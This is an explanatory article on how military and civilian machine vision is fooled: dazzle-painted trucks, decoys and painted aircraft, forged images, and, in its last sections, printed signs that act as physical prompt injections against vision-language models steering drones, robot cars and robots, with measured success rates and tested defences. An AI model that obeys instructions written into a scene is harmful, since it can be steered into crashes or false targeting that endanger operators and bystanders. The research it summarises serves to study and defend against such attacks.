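Here aᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the reference, bᵢ is the brightness at the same place in the new picture, and ā and b̄ are the two averages. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated pictures give about 0.

A reference image might store a row of eight pixels across a wing as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is the bright wing and 0 is the darker concrete. If the seeker records the same row, the correlation r is 1. It stays at 1 if the whole scene becomes brighter, because the formula subtracts the average. If tyres make the middle of the wing as dark as the concrete, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The correlation then drops to 0.58, and software that requires 0.7 would reject the match. Real seekers may compare edges or outlines instead of brightness, but they also depend on the target resembling the reference.

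A trained detector responds to patterns that recur across many labelled pictures of aircraft, rather than to a single reference, so it can recognise a plane it has never seen, from an angle nobody planned for. Tyres may weaken some of those patterns, such as the smooth surface of a wing, but the only way to find out how much is to run the model.

The remedies differ as well. Planners with a recent picture of the bomber can load a new reference that includes the tyres, which will work until the ground crew rearranges them. They could also use a reference that shows the surrounding taxiways and buildings, which tyres would barely affect, but the missile would then find the parking place even if the bomber had moved. A detector's developers instead need to retrain it with labelled examples.

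### Striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began circulating on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

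*Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), from the Russian news site Lenta.ru, says the stripes are supposed to distort the truck's silhouette so that a drone's optics cannot match it to stored target parameters. That sounds like an image-matching seeker, whereas most of the specialists whom Western journalists consulted assumed a trained detector.

Many reports compared the trucks to First World War warships with dazzle paint, which made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading through a periscope. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports Ukrainian experts' objection that such paint was designed against optical rangefinders, worked only on large ships at long distances, and makes practically no sense against machine vision. This is a good argument against the naval comparison, but the paint may still help a truck by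 keeping a drone from recognising it, even if the drone judges its speed perfectly.

### The Hornet and its operator

The paint appeared during a Ukrainian campaign of "middle strikes" on Russian supply routes far behind the front. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian summary of reporting by The Telegraph, cites an open-source monitoring group that identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. One of the main weapons is the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone reported to cost $6,000 in one account and about €4,000 in another.

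Lrytas describes the Hornet's targeting as semi-autonomous and says it was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* wrote that the drone usually flies along roads at about 200 metres, identifies a target and attacks. The basic model has a range of 50 kilometres. An officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation, said his units modify Hornets and other drones to reach up to 250 kilometres and fit some with Starlink satellite links.

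Accounts differ on how much the Hornet's operator decides. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which the operator picks an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. One person could oversee several drones this way. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can also find and strike targets by itself.

In an interview with Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, the Azov officer agreed that the drone can recognise a type of target and engage it without an operator. He then said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, and that his unit's policy reserves it "exclusively" for the operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that supports military inventions, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human".

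These statements are consistent if the software can attack on its own but units choose not to let it. However, "usually" allows for exceptions, and both assurances come from the side that uses the drone.

Who does the searching matters at least as much for a painted truck. Defence Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet, argued that the paint would have only a slight psychological effect once the truck was in an operator's sights. That is probably right, but an operator who supervises several drones may look closely only at what the software flags, so a truck that the software misses may never get into his sights. Newdick likewise thinks the paint is meant to work during the search, not the final approach.

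### Out of distribution

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that forest-green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues for a detector trained on Russian vehicles. If the training pictures included no zebra stripes, he said, the stripes would "certainly" affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the classifier's training images.

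De Cubber also said that a military detector might be especially sensitive to new paint because its developers want it to recognise only a narrow set of targets. If they train it on military buses, they don't want it to label school buses as targets too. A detector that requires military colours is safer around civilian traffic but easier to fool with paint.

Neither expert reported a test on striped trucks, and a detector can still recognise a truck that is out of distribution. The stripes could lower the "truck" score, leave it unchanged or raise it. The nearest measurements come from studies that compared computed patches with ordinary patterns. Ordinary printed designs hid very few vehicles in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, while random colours on car roofs removed much of the detector's precision in Woo and Lee's digital tests. Those patterns covered only part of each vehicle,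 whereas the Russian paint covers nearly the whole vehicle.

Even a small effect could be worthwhile. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, describes the paint as part of a war of attrition, in which each side accumulates small advantages and forces the other to adapt. At May's rate of 130 strikes, paint that prevented one in twenty would save six or seven vehicles a month.

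### Easier to see, and still warm

Russia could also lose trucks because of the paint. A striped truck is much more conspicuous to a person than a green one, so Newdick argues that the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, even through a camera. He adds that developers could train drones to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

Thermal cameras are another problem for the paint. Marijan told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer "very little protection" against a drone that relies mainly on heat (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, republished by Modern Ghana). Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious, saying the result would depend on the quality of the sensors and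 algorithms, how the drone combines its cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

The thermal objection is strongest at night. In sunlight, the stripes may also show up faintly in infrared because they heat unevenly, an effect *CDUPatch* exploited, but there is no particular reason to expect hand-painted stripes to produce a misleading heat pattern. The hot engine would still be visible.

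No strike footage or test has emerged that shows whether the paint worked. The Azov officer said on 9 June that no Russian tactic was yet protecting the trucks effectively, but he was an interested party speaking less than two weeks after the first pictures appeared. His answer also covered nets and men with shotguns posted along the roads. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine was constantly adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but that their effect would become clear only in combat.

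Even strike footage could mislead, because trucks that the software overlooked would not appear in it. A video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint had failed once, and a person rather than the software may have chosen the target. A fair test would compare how often the same drones miss striped and green trucks on the same roads, but probably only the Ukrainian units and their suppliers have the recordings to do this.

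### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, Russian crews would change the pattern, and the cycle would begin again. Moore had described the same problem with tyres, saying that if it takes six months to retrain a model, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again.

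The advantage depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose crews change the pattern every 30 days, and each new pattern works until developers retrain the detector. If retraining takes a week, the paint works for 7 days out of 30. If it takes six months, the paint always works. In the same CSIS discussion, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

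Moore's answer was to let troops label new images and retrain models themselves. About 100 companies entered a Central Command competition for tools to do this. Five were due to hand their models in October 2024 to groups of users, who would then have to manage without the companies' engineers.

Developers might also get ahead of the cycle by rendering trucks in thousands of random paint schemes and training the detector on them before anyone has painted a real truck. The detector would have to rely less on colour and more on shape. Newdick notes that AI can train quickly in simulation, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns.

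Both remedies risk false positives. As Marijan pointed out, a detector trained too hard on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. A detector that ignores paint cannot use the green colour or the Z, which may be the main signs that a truck is military, since a civilian KAMAZ can have the same shape as an army one.

### Stripes or a computed pattern

A computed pattern, like the patches tested on cars, could in principle hide a truck more reliably than stripes, but designing one requires the target model or a good substitute, and Russia may have neither. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, Russian forces have captured a Hornet and taken it apart, but they don't have the software that makes it work. A Russian laboratory would then have to design the pattern against another detector and rely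 on it to fool the Hornet's as well.

A computed pattern costs more to produce than stripes, mostly because it takes more skill. Stripes take some white paint and a few hours of a crew's time. A computed pattern is also painted or printed, but someone must first collect suitable images, run the calculation and check the result from the heights and angles at which drones fly. The crew then has to reproduce the pattern accurately on a real truck. Stripes don't need that accuracy, because a badly painted stripe probably differs from the detector's training images as much as a neat one does.

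Painted stripes and computed patterns stop working for different reasons. Stripes fail once the detector has been trained on enough pictures of striped trucks, or of trucks in all sorts of paint. An update unrelated to camouflage is less likely to affect them, but it could defeat a computed pattern that exploits a quirk of one version of the model. A pattern that works on many models might survive the update. When a disguise fails, a truck crew can paint new stripes the same day, while a laboratory has to recalculate its pattern, preferably using a copy of the new model. Crews get no warning of a software update in either case, so they may learn that a disguise has stopped working only from their losses.

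## Dummies, painted outlines and forged images that pass for targets

Russian crews paint zebra stripes on trucks, hoping to hide them from detectors. They also put out decoys so that a detector or a person might find one and the enemy might waste a drone on it. Decoys are old and generally lawful. Both sides used dummy soldiers and vehicles in the Second World War, according to GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony*. The newer claim is that Russia now builds some decoys to deceive software.

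### Dummy gunners beside the road

In early November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ posted a 12-second video of a road in Russian-held territory. Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site, described three vehicles with gun mounts on the back and the figure of a soldier on one. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* mentions photographs of pickup trucks carrying mock machine guns and mannequins in uniforms and helmets. The vehicles no longer run, according to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026). Exilenova+ also reported roadside shelters and dugouts with dummies inside, but based this on other tips, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*.

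The vehicles imitate mobile fire groups, teams that shoot at drones from trucks. Russia had posted such groups along its supply roads, and Ukrainian drones had begun attacking them as well as the convoys. A dummy might therefore draw a drone away from a real group.

Exilenova+ analysts first suggested that the dummies were "probably" a way of fighting AI-equipped drones that find targets and home in on them by themselves. Focus, another Ukrainian news site, pointed out that the source did not directly state a purpose. Many outlets repeated the guess, but none cited a Russian order or soldier to support it. GeekWeek suggested that the dummies could also mislead reconnaissance about how many troops guard the road. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work.

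Russia was using dummies before anyone linked them to AI. In October 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relayed a report by The Telegraph on uniformed mannequins standing in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. The Telegraph said they were most likely there to attract first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. In June 2025, Exilenova+ said dummies at the front were meant to make FPV pilots waste ammunition, according to Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*. A dummy that fools a pilot may also fool a detector, so its appearance does not show which one the Russians meant to fool.

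If an operator approves every Hornet strike, as Ukrainian officials say, a dummy has to deceive the software that flags targets and then the operator. If a unit lets the drone attack by itself, the dummy only has to deceive the software. None of the November reports describes a drone attacking one of the dummies, so there is no known case of a dummy deceiving either the software or an operator.

### What each sensor has to receive

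What a decoy must reproduce differs a good deal between sensors:

| Sensor | What the decoy must reproduce | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Outline, proportions and colours from the likely angles of approach | A missing shadow, sagging parts, no movement for days |
| Thermal camera | The pattern of warm and cool parts, such as a hot engine or a person's face | The same temperature all over |
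| Radar | An echo of the right strength and, for imaging radar, bright points in the right places | Too weak an echo, or one bright point where a vehicle should have several |
| Radio receiver | Transmissions of the expected kind, at plausible times | Silence |

A mannequin on a broken-down pickup satisfies the first row at best. Real gunners stay warm, but a cold vehicle is not proof of a decoy, because a real truck also cools down a few hours after its driver turns off the engine.

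A small device can look like a large object on radar. Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones are made of foam and wood, which return weak echoes, so each carries a Luneburg lens. The lens is a ball that bends radar waves more strongly towards its centre. It focuses an incoming wave onto a metal surface on its far side, which reflects the wave back the way it came. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the lens gives the drones a radar signature close enough to that of an armed Shahed drone for defenders to treat them as a threat.

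A voice alone can serve as a radio decoy and deceive the people listening. In his essay, a soldier who fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine describes a fake radio call he made on 5 January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that his side may already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Russians listening to the radio had believed the call enough to investigate, which revealed that they held the position.

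### Painted bombers and a submarine on a pier

In September 2023, satellite pictures showed outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the concrete at the Engels base, where crews also laid tyres on real bombers. A month later, the open-source analyst MT Anderson found four painted MiG-31 interceptors and four real ones at Belbek in Crimea. According to Meduza's *Satellite images of Russian airfield in annexed Crimea show fighter jets painted* (2023), the painted jets were easy to tell from the real ones because they cast no shadows.

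A painted aircraft's missing shadow is a large clue. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a tail fin six metres high casts a shadow of 10.4 metres, or about 21 pixels in a satellite picture with half-metre pixels. A crew could paint a shadow too, but it would point the right way for only part of the day.

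In early 2024, Russian forces painted a submarine on a pier at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea and built a solid structure to represent its conning tower. The UK Ministry of Defence thought they probably wanted to confuse drone operators. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* suggested that the decoy was more likely meant to fool image-matching weapons, because the long-range drones Ukraine was known to have flew to fixed coordinates without an operator. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, thought the fighter jets painted at Russian airfields were likely meant to fool attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft shapes.

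The outlines did not deceive the analysts who published the pictures, and none of these reports describes a weapon hitting one. The War Zone doubted that flat paint would fool an infrared seeker, though the solid conning tower makes the submarine more convincing. The Ministry of Defence counted painted aircraft at the Kirovskoe airfield, also in Crimea, and at least 12 other bases. According to Forces News, the ministry added that Russian helicopters still regularly landed on the painted fighters, which would show anyone watching that they were flat.

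### Why a flat picture can be enough

A detector could still accept a painting that an analyst rejects. A camera records brightness and colour but not depth, so an outline painted in the right colours can look much like a real aircraft from directly overhead. Training penalises the detector for missing an aircraft or putting a box on bare concrete, but it does not teach the detector to reject painted aircraft unless the training pictures include some labelled as false. The detector may learn that aircraft usually have a shadow, but it cannot require one, because real aircraft cast hardly any shadow under cloud.

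A painted jet is harder to pass off as real when seen from the side. If a drone sees the airfield from 30 degrees above the horizon, the painting appears half as long along the line of sight and shows no fin or fuselage side. The painter can stretch the picture to compensate, as artists do with pavement drawings that seem to stand up from the ground, but it then looks right from only one direction.

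*PHANTOM* (2025) tested stretched pictures of this kind on road-vehicle detectors. Pictures of the illusion and of a real vehicle correlated at about 0.97 and produced nearly identical values inside YOLOv5. A map of the areas that most influenced the detector's answer highlighted the wheels and rear edges. *PHANTOM* concludes that detectors rely on local visual cues that fit together, and reports that the illusions transferred well between detectors. These results make Bronk's explanation plausible, but road detectors differ from those on attack drones, and no one has published a test on the outlines at Russian bases.

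### The F-16 at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove, a Ukrainian airfield about 200 kilometres from the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) concluded that it was a rubber or wooden decoy, because the air intake was the wrong shape and the wings drooped. Newdick's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (2026) said it might also have been a training aid for ground crews. The modelling magazine Info Eduard added that the canopy looked yellowed and that a first drone had hit the wall of the shelter, so the Russians used at least two.

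UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* presents the strike as a successful deception. But Rubicon, the Russian drone unit responsible, posted that it had destroyed a mock-up used to train engineering and technical staff. Its operators may have realised this only after the attack, or they may have known beforehand and thought a training aircraft worth two drones. They could reportedly steer the BM-35 in real time over Starlink, and no report mentions recognition software, so if the replica deceived anything at Rubicon, it was probably a person rather than a machine. The replica did deceive the Russians who, according to Euromaidan Press, cheered the loss of a real F-16.

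Ukraine also has some real F-16s that cannot fly, which the United States supplied for training. From the air, they would be much harder than a rubber replica to tell from working aircraft, but also much harder to replace.

### Projected pedestrians and hidden stop signs

The best evidence that flat images can make a machine act comes from cars. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X. They defined a "phantom" as an image without depth that a system mistakes for a real object. The Tesla braked when they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Mobileye gave a false notification when they projected a road sign.

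Researchers also hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. A video camera running at 30 frames a second captures about four frames in that time, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than two metres. A person could easily miss the sign. The attack needed no knowledge of the recognition model, and the equipment cost a few hundred dollars.

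The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid pedestrian where there was only light. Nassi and colleagues believe that it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy. If so, a detection by any one sensor was enough, and the phantom had to deceive only the camera. That rule makes sense for braking, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a collision, but for a weapon a false alarm can be a more serious error than a missed target.

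Nassi and colleagues proposed a defence that uses only the camera. Four small networks separately assess an object's light, context, surface and apparent depth, and the system combines their results. For example, a sign projected onto a tree may have the right shape but the wrong surface and surroundings. In their tests, the defence had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

Later work has simplified the attack and extended it to another sensor. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposed hiding phantom signs in printed advertisements, which need no projector or screen. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane lines onto a track to steer a self-driving platform off course. According to the paper, such an attack exploits the model's intended behavior of following lane lines, so there is no hidden flaw to repair.

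*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive lidar, which measures distance and so might be expected to expose a flat picture. A mirror reflects the laser beam onto another surface, and the lidar reports an object along the beam's original path. With six mirrors, the test car's planning software consistently treated this phantom object as a real obstacle, and the car stopped so sharply that a following vehicle would probably have hit it.

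These results come from physical tests, but the tests were done on cars, and the Tesla hardware dates from 2020 or earlier. A projector would be of little use against a drone in daylight. The finding most relevant to targeting is that a system can act on a flat image even when its other sensors have not confirmed it.

### Images of things that were never there

A forger alters the image file instead of the scene, so he needs no plywood or paint. The image may show a real place, but no camera recorded the object or damage that appears there. Most documented cases from 2026 involved images on social media that deceived people rather than machine vision systems.

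In March, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) traced the first picture to a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, which showed every vehicle in the same position as in the post. An AI model had produced the second picture by adding damage. The post had more than 950,000 views. Iran had in fact attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite pictures of the damage existed.

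Another viral picture from that month was generated entirely by a Google AI model, as Islam found in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. It showed three decoy jets painted at an Iranian airbase, with a crater where an American bomb had supposedly hit the middle one. Because the picture is fake, it is not evidence that anyone bombed a painted aircraft. One Facebook post of it drew more than 224,000 reactions.

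Forgers have also altered drone video. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted at least 35 suspected cases between June and August. In most, Russian soldiers appeared to raise flags in places Russia had not captured. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes one such video, in which someone had added a soldier with a flag to reconnaissance drone footage.

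Some of these videos may have been aimed at Russian commanders. ISW thinks some units may have used them to claim they had met their deadlines. A Russian source reported that a general dismissed a regiment's commander after one forgery was discovered.

Investigators have several ways to catch a forgery:

- Google's SynthID tool looks for a hidden watermark that Google's AI models put in their pictures. It identified the Iranian jets and, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the supposed radar in Qatar. A watermark is strong evidence of forgery, but its absence proves little, since the forger may have used another company's model.
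- A search for the original picture can reveal what the forger added. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared a supposed aerial view with real satellite images of American bases in Kuwait and found no match.
- Physical errors can expose a fake without any software. DW found plumes of smoke at nearly identical stages in one picture, and ISW found soldiers of impossible height and a flag that melted into a roof.
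- Detection software estimates whether an AI model made a picture. It flagged only 10 of ISW's 35 suspected videos with high confidence, and ISW says it sometimes misses changes that a trained person can see. DW warns that it also produces false positives.

Checking the location is a standard way to verify war footage, but it does not help detect the faked flag videos, because only the soldier is fake and the village is real and in the right place.

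No documented case involved a forged image entering a targeting system. An army that receives video directly from its own drones would not normally use footage from Telegram instead. The risk is greater for analysts who use public or commercial images. DW notes that satellite companies restricted access to high-resolution images during the Iran war, which made independent comparison harder as the number of forgeries grew.

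### When a decoy pays for itself

The War on the Rocks essay, published in October 2026, uses two measures of a decoy's value: whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost, and whether it gives its owner more freedom to act. Air decoys can do very well by the first measure. A Gerbera or Parodiya costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. This advantage can disappear against Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500 and can be cheaper than the decoy it destroys.

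Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, about 40%, were decoys. If defenders could not tell decoys from strike drones and used one interceptor on each, about two in five interceptors would be wasted. An Associated Press investigation found that radar could not distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones. Some decoys also carried cameras to locate air defences, so they could be useful even if nobody fired at them.

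On the ground, the attacker has the price advantage. A high-end inflatable copy of an armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while an FPV drone costs about $400 without its special sensor or explosive. A $10,000 decoy would have to attract 25 such drones to cover its price, or four drones with thermal cameras, which cost about $2,500 each in 2024.

This comparison leaves out the real vehicles that a decoy may save. A decoy pays for itself if

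n · c + q · V > D

where n is the number of drones it attracts, c is the price of each drone, q is the average number of real vehicles it saves, V is the value of a vehicle and D is the price of the decoy. Suppose a $10,000 inflatable attracts three $400 drones and the real vehicle is worth $1 million. The drones account for $1,200, so the decoy has to save an average of only 0.0088 vehicles, or fewer than one for every hundred decoys. An inflatable that seems absurdly expensive next to a $400 drone can therefore be a bargain next to a tank. The hard part is measuring q, because nobody can observe which real vehicles the drones would otherwise have hit.

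The essay says an ideal decoy would cost a fraction of $400 and imitate heat or radio signals, but it found no documented use of one at that price. Russia's roadside dummies may be cheap enough because they are made from scrap vehicles and old uniforms, but they probably imitate only what an ordinary camera records.

The author also founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He suggests that a new decoy may deceive a classifier only until its developers retrain it. He expects this period to be short but does not estimate its length, because armies do not publish what their classifiers decide. Even a rejected decoy might use up some of the classifier's capacity or an analyst's time.

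## Written words and altered images that mislead vision-language models

An ordinary detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a detector trained on trucks and tanks cannot report a bulldozer until its developers retrain it. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text or commands. An operator can ask it to find "a white pickup with a broken headlight" even though nobody trained it on that class. It can also read writing in the scene, so anyone who writes on an object in the camera's view can add words to the model's input.

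### An apple labelled "iPod"

OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in early 2021. One of its networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, v, and another turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, t. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, explains how it learns from ordinary captions. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions, where

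similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

To classify a picture, the user writes down some possible labels, and CLIP chooses the one most similar to the picture.

In March 2021, OpenAI showed that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the word "pizza" likewise made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. Goh, Olah and others (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit their colleague Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read and suggesting that attackers could exploit this.

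OpenAI attributed the weakness to joint training on text and images. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. A photograph of a shop with "bakery" over the door probably has "bakery" in its caption, so reading the sign helps CLIP match the photograph to its caption. Training does much less to teach it to distinguish a bakery from a piece of paper with "bakery" written on it.

CLIP can choose the wrong label and still register the apple. Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "iPod" and 0.24 to "apple". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the logits are 28 and 24, and "iPod" gets a score of 98%. The picture still matches "apple" nearly as well, and a label that mentioned both the apple and the note might have scored higher than either. A targeting system that uses only the best match would discard the close match to "apple".

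### Which models resist a label

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed hundreds of kinds of object beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. They tested each model on 1,162 pictures, with and without the writing, and made it choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of CLIP's type, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Larger models of this type were no more resistant, but training data made a big difference. One design scored from 68% to 92% on the pictures with writing, depending on the dataset used to train it.

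Models that answer in text usually pass the output of an image network to a language model, and among these, larger models did tend to be more accurate. The LLaVA models in the test all used the same OpenAI image network, which on its own chose correctly for only 34% of the labelled pictures. Accuracy rose to 58% with a 13-billion-parameter language model and to 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, scored 97%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91%. Larger models were not always more accurate, though, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 71%.

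GPT-4o could therefore nearly always tell a clock from a note with "taxi" on it. But a robot's controller has to choose the robot's next action, and a sign can legitimately affect that choice.

### Signs that redirect drones and robots

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to change the decisions of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model with 8 billion parameters. They assumed the attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but not its internals. Their software searched for wording, colours and placement that worked across several pictures of a scene, because an attacker cannot know which picture a moving drone will take.

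The researchers tested three tasks on collections of pictures. In the first, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In the second, a system called CloudTrack searched aerial pictures for a vehicle the user had described in words. An ordinary open-vocabulary detector proposed cars, and the vision-language model decided which one matched. The third was driving. They also printed signs for a small robot car that should have stopped because another robot was in its path.

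The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows show results for pictures that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial search for a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
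| Real robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without the sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was easier to mislead in every row, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. That ability helped it ignore an irrelevant note, but apparently also made it more responsive to a relevant sign.

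In the search task, the user was looking for a particular police department's patrol car. Lettering on a black civilian car made the system report that car as the patrol car. The real police vehicle in the picture was unmarked, and the model had not confirmed it as a match even without the attack. The example shows a false positive, but gives no evidence that a sign can stop the system from finding a vehicle it would otherwise have found.

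In one explanation, the robot car's model, GPT-4o, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, but this one shows that recognising the obstacle was not enough to prevent the error.

The drones flew only in simulation. In one test, a drone always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on a roof strewn with debris. It then landed on the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs. The real car drove in university corridors, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). The car's rates appear to be based on the commands the model gave when shown photographs from the car's camera, rather than on collisions.

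### A ground vehicle outdoors

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed a less informed attacker, who could not query the system and did not know what its user had asked. The researchers tested candidate instructions offline, then placed the chosen text where an image network's attention was strongest. In simulated indoor and outdoor scenes, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%, perhaps because it was worse at reading text in images.

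The team then put printed text in front of a real ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a model on a server. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation tests. The tests took place in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. Ling and colleagues do not report separate rates for each site, so the outdoor results cannot be compared with the simulations. They also acknowledge that conditions were fairly controlled.

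The attack's success rate fell sharply with distance, from 81% to 99% at one metre to 50% to 89% at three metres and 5% to 36% at five metres. Darkness reduced it less, and the attack still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time at night. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the success rate fell to between 3% and 31% in tests by Ling and colleagues, who nevertheless call the attack highly robust to viewing angle.

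Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. First, every model had the same name by default, and the researchers found that models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by name, but an enemy might not know a military system's name. Second, they counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained a chosen word, so a reply that mentioned the sign without obeying it could also count.

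Both groups used models from 2024 or early 2025, so their results do not establish how often the commercial models of late 2026 would obey a sign. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies another form of interference, scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer, which could be harmful even if the model's final answer is right.

### Ignoring or masking the text

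Ling and colleagues tried to defend the model either by instructing it to ignore text in the scene or by masking the text with text-recognition software before the model received the picture. Each defence had a strict version that covered all text and a loose version that covered only text that seemed irrelevant or harmful, or that contained listed keywords.

All four defenses reduced the attack's success, and masking all text worked best. But a robot that cannot read signs may be unable to find a room or obey a road closure. The loose versions preserved more useful text but let more attacks through, because the attack did not need obviously malicious words.

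Even in a system that only has to recognise vehicles, masking all text would remove words such as "ambulance" or "press", which can be the clearest evidence that a vehicle is not a target. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters, further training and provable defences, but did not test any. Their attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a keyword list in one language would not be enough.

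### Altered files and current commercial models

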